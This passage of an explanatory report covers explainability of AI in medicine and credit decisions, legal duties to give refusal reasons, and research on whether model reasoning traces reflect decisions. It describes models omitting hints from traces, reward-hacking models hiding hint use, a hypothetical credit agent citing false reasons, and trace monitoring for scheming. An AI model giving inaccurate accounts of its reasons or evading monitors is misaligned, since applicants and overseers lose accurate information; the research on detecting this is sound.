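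But an aspirin tablet has the same composition in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can fall when it meets different patients, equipment or record-keeping, and its developer can change it quickly. The FDA recognised part of this problem in a 2025 request for comments, reported by Medical Device Network. It noted that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. London's argument therefore supports validating a model in the setting where doctors will use it, and for as long as they use it. The 510(k) route does not always require this, since the FDA cleared UpDoc without clinical testing.

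Babic, Gerke and colleagues object to explanations for a different reason in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Most tools for explaining an opaque model fit a second, simpler model to its outputs. The doctor then reads an explanation based on the simpler model, which may not reflect how the original model produced its output, and may gain a false sense of understanding. They want regulators to focus on how well a device works when its intended users operate it, using clinical trials if necessary.

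Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. One method they criticise is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model. A heat map may highlight part of a lung in a patient with suspected pneumonia, but it does not show whether the model detected fluid there or an irrelevant detail of the image. Doctors tend to assume it detected fluid because that is what they would look for.

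Explanations too crude to justify a single diagnosis can still be useful to developers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined models that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. The models did much worse on images from other hospitals, and heat maps and related methods helped to show why. The models were relying partly on features such as text markers at the edges of the images.

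### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, agrees that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin would instead use models that people can understand directly, such as short scoring systems. She disputes that these are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure.

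The best medical example for her position is a study of pneumonia patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe how an earlier system had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. But a hospital that used the system to decide whom to send home might have sent home the patients who needed that treatment. Doctors could see and remove the mistake in a readable model, and the one that Caruana and colleagues built was about as accurate as more complex models.

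Ordinary validation would probably have missed this. In test data from the same hospitals, patients with asthma would again have survived more often, so the prediction would have looked correct. A supporter of validation can reply that the developer tested the wrong thing, because the system predicted who would survive under existing care and the hospital wanted to know who could safely go without it. A trial of the actual decision could have exposed the difference, but it would have put its patients at some risk and cost more than reading the model.

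Rudin's argument is harder to apply to language models. Nobody has a short scoring system that can hold a conversation with a patient or summarise a hundred pages of notes, so the choice is often between an opaque model and no automation. UpDoc's design may be a partial solution, because the doctor can read the rule that sets the insulin dose and only the conversation depends on an opaque model. Steptoe expects later products to let the model make more of the decision, and a developer would then have to show why a readable rule could not do the same job.

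### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The dispute depends partly on whether doctors can use explanations to recognise bad advice. If they can, regulators have a reason to require explanations even for a well-tested device. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help in this way in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised experiment published in the medical journal JAMA and involving 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

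The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive participant could have noticed something wrong.

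| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Without AI, the participants were right 73 percent of the time. The biased advice lowered accuracy far more than the good advice raised it, and the heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the percentage points lost. The 95 percent confidence interval for this recovery was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment did not establish that heat maps helped, though it could not rule out a modest benefit. The participants also read written cases under no clinical pressure, and a heat map contains much less information than a written explanation.

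Written explanations did better in a 2025 experiment with language-model advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had radiologists make 2,020 assessments of cases with medical images. Some received no help, and others received a diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percent compared with no help and by 7.2 percent compared with the diagnosis alone. The researchers conclude that it helped the radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Reasoning can have this benefit without being faithful, because a radiologist can check a statement such as "the lesion has a smooth border" against the image whether or not the border influenced the model.

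Fluent advice can mislead even doctors who know its risks. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They all worked through six cases with advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the group given correct advice, although everyone was free to ignore the model. The experiment did not compare advice with and without reasons, so it does not contradict Spitzer and colleagues. But it suggests that a regulator should test doctors with both correct and incorrect advice before counting an explanation as a safeguard.

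A regulator can also measure how a doctor and a language model perform together in real clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients felt afterwards, and some of its authors worked for OpenAI, which supplied the model. But it tested the tool with its intended users, as Babic and colleagues recommend, and its results do not depend on whether the warnings reflected the model's actual reasons.

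## Refused credit: laws that give the applicant reasons

A well-tested medical device can help a patient even if nobody can explain it, but good test results are less useful to someone who has been refused a loan. That person may suspect a mistake or discrimination, and will want to know what to change before applying again. They could not learn this from a record of the application, the model's version and the refusal. Laws in the US and the EU therefore give applicants a right to the actual reasons for the decision.

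### The principal reasons for a refusal

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, gives applicants who are refused credit the right to reasons. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that the required notices make credit decisions more transparent and help protect applicants. A lender that has to state its reasons will find it harder to hide an unlawful reason.

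Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, points out in a letter to Congress that vague reasons do not comply. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score.

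Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to give a particular number of reasons, and the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. But the lender must include every principal reason, even one that might puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car.

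In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the law requires a faithful explanation, not merely a plausible one. The regulation's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, but a lender may not just tick the closest one. The text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. That lender's notice should say "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate.

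A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The lender must know which factors mattered, but it need not describe the model's inner workings.

It is less obvious how the rules apply to an agent. Regulation B distinguishes statistically sound credit scoring systems from all other methods, which it calls judgmental. A general-purpose language model that nobody has validated on borrowers' repayment records would probably count as judgmental. In that case, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, and with an agent there may be no such person. If the same test applied to the agent, its action record would help to rule out false reasons, since a document the agent never opened could not have been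 a source of its reasons. But the action record would not show which of the opened documents led to the refusal.

Some lenders combine a score with a judgmental review. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but fails the review, the lender's reasons must come from the review. So if a conventional model passed an applicant and an agent then rejected them, the lender could not take its reasons from the conventional model, although those reasons would be much easier to produce.

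### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that the duty to give reasons is the same whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender cannot excuse a breach because its model is too complicated or opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied this to the sample forms, telling lenders that use AI not to rely on checklist reasons that fail to identify the real ones accurately and specifically. The CFPB considered specific reasons particularly important when a model uses data from outside the application or credit file, because applicants may not expect such data to count. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too general a reason.

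The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the CFPB withdrew them along with many other documents and did not reject their reasoning. The Act and Regulation B remain in force, and Regulation B makes no exception for models that nobody understands. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, but the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* describes changes to other parts of it, including those on disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another.

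The CFPB may have issued a replacement. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a May 2026 circular with much the same message as the one from 2022. But Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, and the National Consumer Law Center's letter, written in August, still relies on the withdrawn circulars, so a lender would be safer starting from the regulation itself.

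The Colorado General Assembly has passed its own law, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed rules in August. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the proposal required a notice within 30 days that gives specific principal reasons and describes the roles of the automated system and any human reviewers. It also required further explanation when a decision relied on an inference or a risk score. The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

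Federal law requires much less when a landlord rejects a tenant or a bank refuses a customer an account. If the decision used a report from a consumer reporting agency, the notice must identify the agency but need not give reasons. A bank could therefore use one agent for both loans and current accounts, and federal law would require it to give reasons only to the people it refused a loan. The National Consumer Law Center wants Congress to extend the duty to give reasons.

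### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the leading case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was puzzling because CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, recounts that an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK the required information. The court that had to enforce that decision asked the EU's Court of Justice what information the company had to give CK.

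The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (27 February 2025) entitles a person in CK's position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

The Court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be a concise and intelligible enough explanation. CK could have received a complete and accurate formula and still not known what had gone wrong. The billions of parameters in a language model would be even less useful. A long reasoning trace, even a faithful one, might also not be concise and intelligible enough.

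The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it goes beyond Regulation B, which lets a lender name a factor without saying what difference it made.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, and the Court found that incompatible with the GDPR. As the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains, a company that claims a trade secret must disclose the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. This procedure may achieve little if a lender rents its language model from a provider, because the lender can't give a court information that the provider has never shared. Colorado's lawmakers gave more weight to secrecy, and according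 to IRMI, the state's disclosure duty doesn't require a company to reveal a trade secret.

The right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing, but a decision signed by a human may still be covered. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The right might therefore still apply when a loan officer approves nearly everything an agent recommends.

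### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers most uses that Annex III lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. If a decision made using one of these systems significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when a human makes the decision with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

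Applicants may have to wait for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, although the GDPR right already applies. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed the Act's duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it is uncertain whether an applicant could rely on it before that date.

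### SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals on one refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, where D is card debt and I is yearly income, both in thousands of dollars:

score = 80 − D × (10 − 0.2 × I)

Suppose a credit model requires 64 points for approval and subtracts 4 points for every $1,000 of debt. An applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $9,000 scores 44 and is refused. Anyone can read this model's rules and check the explanation tools' output against them.

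SHAP compares the applicant with others and divides the difference in score among the inputs. A full calculation uses many other applicants, but this example uses one typical applicant. Someone who earns $40,000 and owes $4,000 scores 72, which is 28 points more than the applicant's 44. Lowering the income to $30,000 first reduces the score by 8 points (from 72 to 64). Lowering it after raising the debt to $9,000 reduces the score by 18 (from 62 to 44). SHAP attributes the average, 13 points, to income and the other 15 to debt.

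SHAP's result depends on whom the applicant is compared with. For credit scores, the CFPB lets lenders choose the reasons they give by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose people who only just pass typically earn $40,000 and owe $8,000, which gives them 64 points. The applicant's score is then 20 points lower, and SHAP attributes 17 of those points to income and 3 to debt.

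| Method | Result for the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with a typical applicant | Debt −15 points, income −13 |
| SHAP, compared with someone who only just passed | Income −17 points, debt −3 |
| LIME | $1,000 less debt adds 4 points, $1,000 more income adds about 1.8 |
| Counterfactual | Would have passed with debt of $4,000, or with income of about $41,200 |

The main reason changes from debt to income, although the applicant and the model are the same. With two inputs, the lender could list both, but with 100 inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison group could determine which reasons the applicant sees. A regulator could limit this discretion by requiring lenders to choose the comparison group before they receive the applications.

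LIME's weights apply only to small changes in the applicant's data. For someone who earns $40,000, paying off $1,000 of debt would add 2 points instead of 4.

The counterfactual is the easiest for an applicant to use, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think such statements may suit ordinary consumers better than technical explanations. But there are two counterfactuals here, and the lender must decide how a dollar of debt compares with a dollar of income before calling either one the smallest change. A notice that mentioned only debt could breach Regulation B if income was also a principal reason.

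Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that these tools may misrepresent the model, and that an explanation that holds for one group of applicants may not hold for others. They add that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. In this example we can check the tools' output against the formula, but a lender with a large neural network has only the output. The paper cites research showing that people can manipulate opaque models to produce plausible but misleading explanations. A lender could therefore use a misleading SHAP chart to hide an unlawful factor.

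### When the model reads free text

An agent might read bank statements, an employer's letter and the applicant's explanation of a missed payment. These documents have no fixed columns for income and debt, so the lender must first decide what counts as an input.

SHAP and LIME can treat each word or passage as an input, remove some of them and measure how the probability of refusal changes. With 20 passages there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, so the lender would have to test a sample. Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. For example, removing "not" from "has not missed a payment" reverses its meaning. A list of influential words also doesn't give the reason for a refusal. If "March" received a high weight, someone would still have to find out whether it mattered because of a missed payment or a new job.

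Counterfactuals carry over better, because the lender can edit a whole fact and leave the rest of the file alone. It could change "employed for three months" to "employed for three years" and see whether the agent approves the loan. As with the 10:02 sale, the lender would need to run both versions repeatedly. It would also have to think of the right fact to edit, and the possible edits are unlimited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Singapore's financial regulator found a general lack of established methods for explaining the output of generative AI.

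A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using the language model only to extract the applicant's income, debts and length of employment from the documents. A readable scorecard could then make the decision, much as UpDoc's dosing program follows a doctor's rule, and the scorecard would supply the reasons. The model might still misread $39,000 as $30,000, but an applicant who saw the recorded figure could correct it. However, the lender could no longer use details that the scorecard leaves out, and it may have wanted a language model in order to use them.

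### Asking the model why it refused

A lender could ask the agent for its reasons and paste the answer into the refusal notice. This would take almost no work, and the answer would probably be better written than most refusal letters.

Suppose the agent refuses an applicant and, when the lender asks why, writes that the applicant's debts are high relative to their income. Both figures are correct. The lender then tests the explanation by changing the application. When it halves the debts, the agent still refuses in 90 of 100 runs. When it restores the debts and removes a sentence about a career break after having a child, the agent approves in 85 of 100. The career break seems to have mattered much more than the debts. If the lender had relied on the agent's explanation in its notice, it would have failed to disclose a principal reason for the refusal, one that might be evidence of sex discrimination.

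The agent's answer would not have revealed the problem. A language model is trained on many accounts of why banks refuse loans, so it can easily produce a typical reason whether or not that reason applied. This is much like ticking the closest item on the sample form, which Regulation B does not allow. A reasoning trace from before the decision would be somewhat better evidence, but it can also leave out decisive factors.

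The lender could still use the agent's answer as a lead, testing each stated reason by changing the relevant fact and sending the applicant only those that made a difference to the decision. However, this would catch false reasons more reliably than missing ones. In the example, the lender found the career break only because it tested a sentence that the agent had not mentioned.

### The comparison with human loan officers

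A lender might reply that loan officers do not always know their own reasons either. Psychologists have good evidence for this in other settings. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A loan officer who refused an applicant out of dislike might similarly cite the applicant's debts as the reason and believe it.

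Regulation B's standard for judgmental decisions requires a loan officer's actual reasons, even though regulators can seldom prove that an officer has given false ones. It would be unfair to demand certainty from an agent when nobody demands it from a person. But the fact that lenders have often escaped the duty to give actual reasons is a weak argument for relaxing it.

A loan officer who misstates their reasons may affect a few hundred applicants a year, but a lender could use the same agent for every application, so one hidden factor could affect all of them. The lender can also run an agent again on the same file with one fact changed, which it cannot do with an officer, who will remember the first decision. An agent's account of its own reasons may be no better than a person's, but the lender can check it much more effectively and has less excuse for not doing so.

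## Experiments on whether a reasoning trace reflects the decision

A lender can find out whether a fact in an application mattered by changing it and running the agent again. Researchers test reasoning traces similarly. They add something to the prompt and, if the model's answer changes, check whether the trace mentions the addition. Traces often omit it, but how often depends on the model, the kind of influence and the scoring method. Traces are much more informative when the model could not have reached its answer without writing out the steps.

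### How the hint test works

Most of this research uses some version of the hint test. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the trace acknowledges this. The researcher ignores questions on which the model did not switch to the hinted option. The score is a simple fraction:

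faithfulness rate = M / S

Here S is the number of times the model switches to the hinted option, and M is the number of those switches in which the trace mentions the hint. Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions, the model switches on 60 of them, and 15 of those traces mention the hint. The rate is 15/60, or 25 percent.

Some of the 60 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently the second time. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, correct for this by counting how often the model switches to an option that the hint did not favour:

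corrected rate = M / (S − O / (n − 2))

O is the number of those other switches, and n is the number of options. Suppose each question has four options, and on 20 questions the model switched to one of the two options that were neither its first answer nor the hinted one. If chance switches are spread evenly across the options, about 10 of the 60 switches to the hinted option were also due to chance. That leaves 50, so the corrected rate is 15/50, or 30 percent.

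Chance switches may not be spread evenly across the other options, though. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without any hint (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A model that can rule out two wrong options will switch to the right one more often than the correction assumes. If the hint also points to the right answer, some of these chance switches will be counted as unfaithful traces. *CRoS* (2026) avoids most of this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly on its own and hints that point to a wrong answer, which the model is unlikely to give by chance.

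### Results from 2023 to 2025

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these features changed models' answers without appearing in the traces. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that disputes the usual reading of this work, says the comparison did show that the trace could not have been the only thing that determined the answer, because the traces stayed roughly the same while the answers changed.

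In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, added mistakes to them or reworded them, and checked whether the answer changed. The trace affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions for reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so an examiner should not treat length as evidence that a trace is faithful. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them in under 2 percent of cases.

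### Young's test of 12 open models

Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched answers 10,276 times. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the traces and judged that 69.7 percent relied on the hint, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

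The kind of hint also made a large difference. The table leaves out the sixth kind, which only changed the order of the options and caused few switches.

| Content of the hint | Share of switches acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
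| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models mentioned rule-breaking hints much more often than social ones. This is a problem for regulated firms because the ordinary influences on their agents are closer to the hints in the first two rows. For example, a credit agent may see that the lender refused the same customer last year, and a trading agent may see a senior manager's opinion of a share. An average across all hints could make these agents' traces look more reliable than they are.

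Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its answers. A keyword search is a crude measure, but a gap this large suggests that a firm that stores only the agent's final message may lose the best evidence of what influenced the agent.

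In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 percent of cases, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. In a companion paper, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, a method that accepted almost any mention of the professor gave 97.3 percent, while one that required the trace to depend on the professor's opinion gave 53.9 percent. If a regulator required traces to be 80 percent faithful, the same models could pass or fail depending on the scoring method.

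### Mehta's test of prompts that ask for disclosure

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of trials. This figure is not comparable with Young's because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In the main experiment, the most common outcome was a correct answer with no mention of the hint. Omitting the hint does not make a trace unfaithful if the model did not use it.

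Mehta's attempts to increase disclosure are more relevant to regulation. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning raised the disclosure rate only to 21.8 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised it to 100 percent. But in 220 trials with the same instruction and no hint, Mehta still counted a hint as reported in 68.2 percent. In a further experiment, models given the instruction answered correctly less often (27.7 percent, compared with 43.6 percent without it) and followed the misleading hints more often.

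Some of the false reports may be scoring errors. Mehta searched for words such as "hint" and "I notice", so a reply saying there were no hints could have counted as reporting one. The accuracy comparison is also uncertain because the groups did not answer matched questions. Even so, a firm should test an instruction such as "disclose everything that influenced you" before relying on it, since an examiner could receive a list of factors that did not affect the decision.

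Mehta also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it. In the trials without special instructions, 99.4 percent of replies stated that the model had noticed a hint. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out of their traces, but the evidence does not support a claim about intention. The question mentioned hints, and a model can find a hint by rereading the prompt, whether or not the hint affected its first answer. Mehta acknowledges that the question may have encouraged the reply.

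### Corruption tests

Corruption tests check whether the written steps affect the answer at all. Suppose an agent calculates in its trace that a holding is worth €500,000 and concludes that the holding is small enough to keep. A tester changes the figure to €5 million and has the agent continue from there. If the agent still decides to keep the holding for the same stated reason, the calculation probably had little to do with the decision.

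In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini damaged models' own reasoning traces in four ways: adding an arithmetic error, reversing a piece of logic, swapping a fact and deleting a step. Saffarini tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 30 problems, for a total of 1,320 trials. By Saffarini's measure, the traces were faithful in 56.1 percent of trials. The newest models scored 67 to 69 percent, older ones 50 to 59 percent and the smallest 35 to 42 percent. In a companion paper, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini reports that in about a fifth of trials the answer did not change, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked.

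Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted trace contained an error. They found it in only 1.5 percent of cases, or 4.1 percent with a hint. Detection rose above 95 percent when the trace followed a fixed "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, but only because the template reduced the task to matching text. A firm that planned to have one model check another's traces for mistakes would need to test the checking model on realistic traces.

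A high score on a corruption test can overstate how much a model relied on the reasoning in a trace, because many traces state the answer near the end and the model may copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models traces with a conflicting answer written in them and found that they tended to give the written answer rather than the result of their own correct calculation. A low score can also mislead, because a model that can answer without the trace will keep its answer however badly the trace is damaged. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises this kind of doubt about Lanham and colleagues' measure.

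*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence at a time from their reasoning. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary for the answer. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the figure was 74 to 88 percent on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent on the sixth, a set of medical exam questions. A firm therefore can't assume that a model whose written steps matter in arithmetic will also depend on them when it recommends a treatment.

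### Whether an incomplete trace is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought is not an explanation, and they are particularly concerned that researchers treat it as one. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that build chain of thought into a model or dataset also present it as a way of interpreting the model. In their sample, 16 of the 42 medical papers did. They want developers to keep traces but check them with further tests, including ones of cause and effect.

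Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think the hint test has given traces a worse reputation than they deserve. A short text can't describe all the numerical operations a model performs at once, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. Similarly, a doctor who explains a prescription by the patient's symptoms but doesn't mention a colleague's recommendation may still have given real reasons.

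To test this, they took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed something. The answer changed for more than 20 percent of the failed traces in many settings, and for 60 percent in the most favourable setting among the three small models they mainly studied. In another test, they made a model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one of the small models, at least half of the failed traces they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

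They also asked how often the hint would appear if the model had more chances to mention it. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The researcher runs the same hinted question many times and keeps the n runs in which the answer switches. Of these, c have traces that mention the hint. If the researcher picks k of the n traces at random, the chance that at least one mentions the hint is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if 20 runs switch and two of their traces mention the hint, the chance is 10 percent when the researcher picks one trace and about 76 percent when they pick ten.

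With the professor hint, faithful@16 reached almost 90 percent for one small model and stayed below 50 percent for the other two. The score hardly rose for hints in data tags or visual markers. Zaman and Srivastava think the rise for the professor hint suggests that the hint shaped the reasoning in every run, but most traces were too brief to mention it.

The rise alone is weak evidence for this, because faithful@k goes up with k even if mentions happen by chance. A model with a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint in each run would have an 81 percent chance of doing so at least once in 16 runs. The flat results for the other hints could mean that the chance of a mention in each run was close to zero. Also, when the model that judged the traces reported a mention, it was right only 36 percent of the time, and one false report among 16 traces is enough to count as a success. Zaman and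 Srivastava repeated the tests with the dots and the unlearned steps on traces that contained no words from the hint, and the conclusions of those tests held.

Their best evidence comes from measuring a hint's direct effect on the answer separately from its effect through the trace. To measure the direct effect, they add the hint but keep the trace from the run without it. To measure the effect through the trace, they remove the hint but insert the trace the model wrote with the hint. Suppose the probability of the hinted option is 10 percent at the start, 30 percent with the hint and the old trace, and 25 percent without the hint but with the new trace. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the effect through the trace is 15. For the professor hint, the effect through the trace was positive on every task for all three small models, although none of the inserted traces mentioned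 the professor.

A trace that omits a factor may still have affected the decision, but a lender that relies on it could leave a principal reason out of its notice to the applicant. Suppose a career break makes a credit agent write more about the applicant's debts, and that passage then leads it to refuse. Everything in the trace might be true, but the applicant would not learn about the career break. Under Regulation B, it would make no difference whether the trace was unfaithful or just incomplete.

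### Complete accounts and useful warnings

Someone who monitors an agent for misconduct needs only enough signs of trouble in the trace to justify a closer look, so the trace can be incomplete. METR argues that traces are often good enough for this purpose, especially when a model has to write out its reasoning to do the task.

METR gave models mathematics problems that the models had failed to solve in ten attempts, each with one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the letters in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR measured how often a model could work out each clue without writing anything first. In 21,272 runs with clues that the model could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three traces that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out.

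This standard is more lenient than the hint test's. A trace in which the model attributed the numbers to a dream would pass if it included all the arithmetic. A monitor could still notice that the arithmetic had nothing to do with the original problem. METR showed another model, OpenAI's o3, only the problem, the trace and the answer. That model recognised 99.3 percent of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that had not. It did almost as well on simple clues, where the traces often failed the stricter test.

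A monitor with those rates would be a useful filter, but not a basis for penalties. If ten of an agent's 10,000 decisions involved misconduct, the monitor would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 380 innocent decisions. Its accuracy might be lower in practice, because METR had instructed the models to use the clues, which may have made them write about the clues more, and because the runs with and without clues came from different prompts.

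METR also says that behaviour that requires no complicated reasoning may leave no sign in the trace. One of its examples is taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé. A biased refusal of credit is a similar case. An agent scheming to mislead other traders over several days would probably need to plan more, and would be more likely to write some of the plan down.

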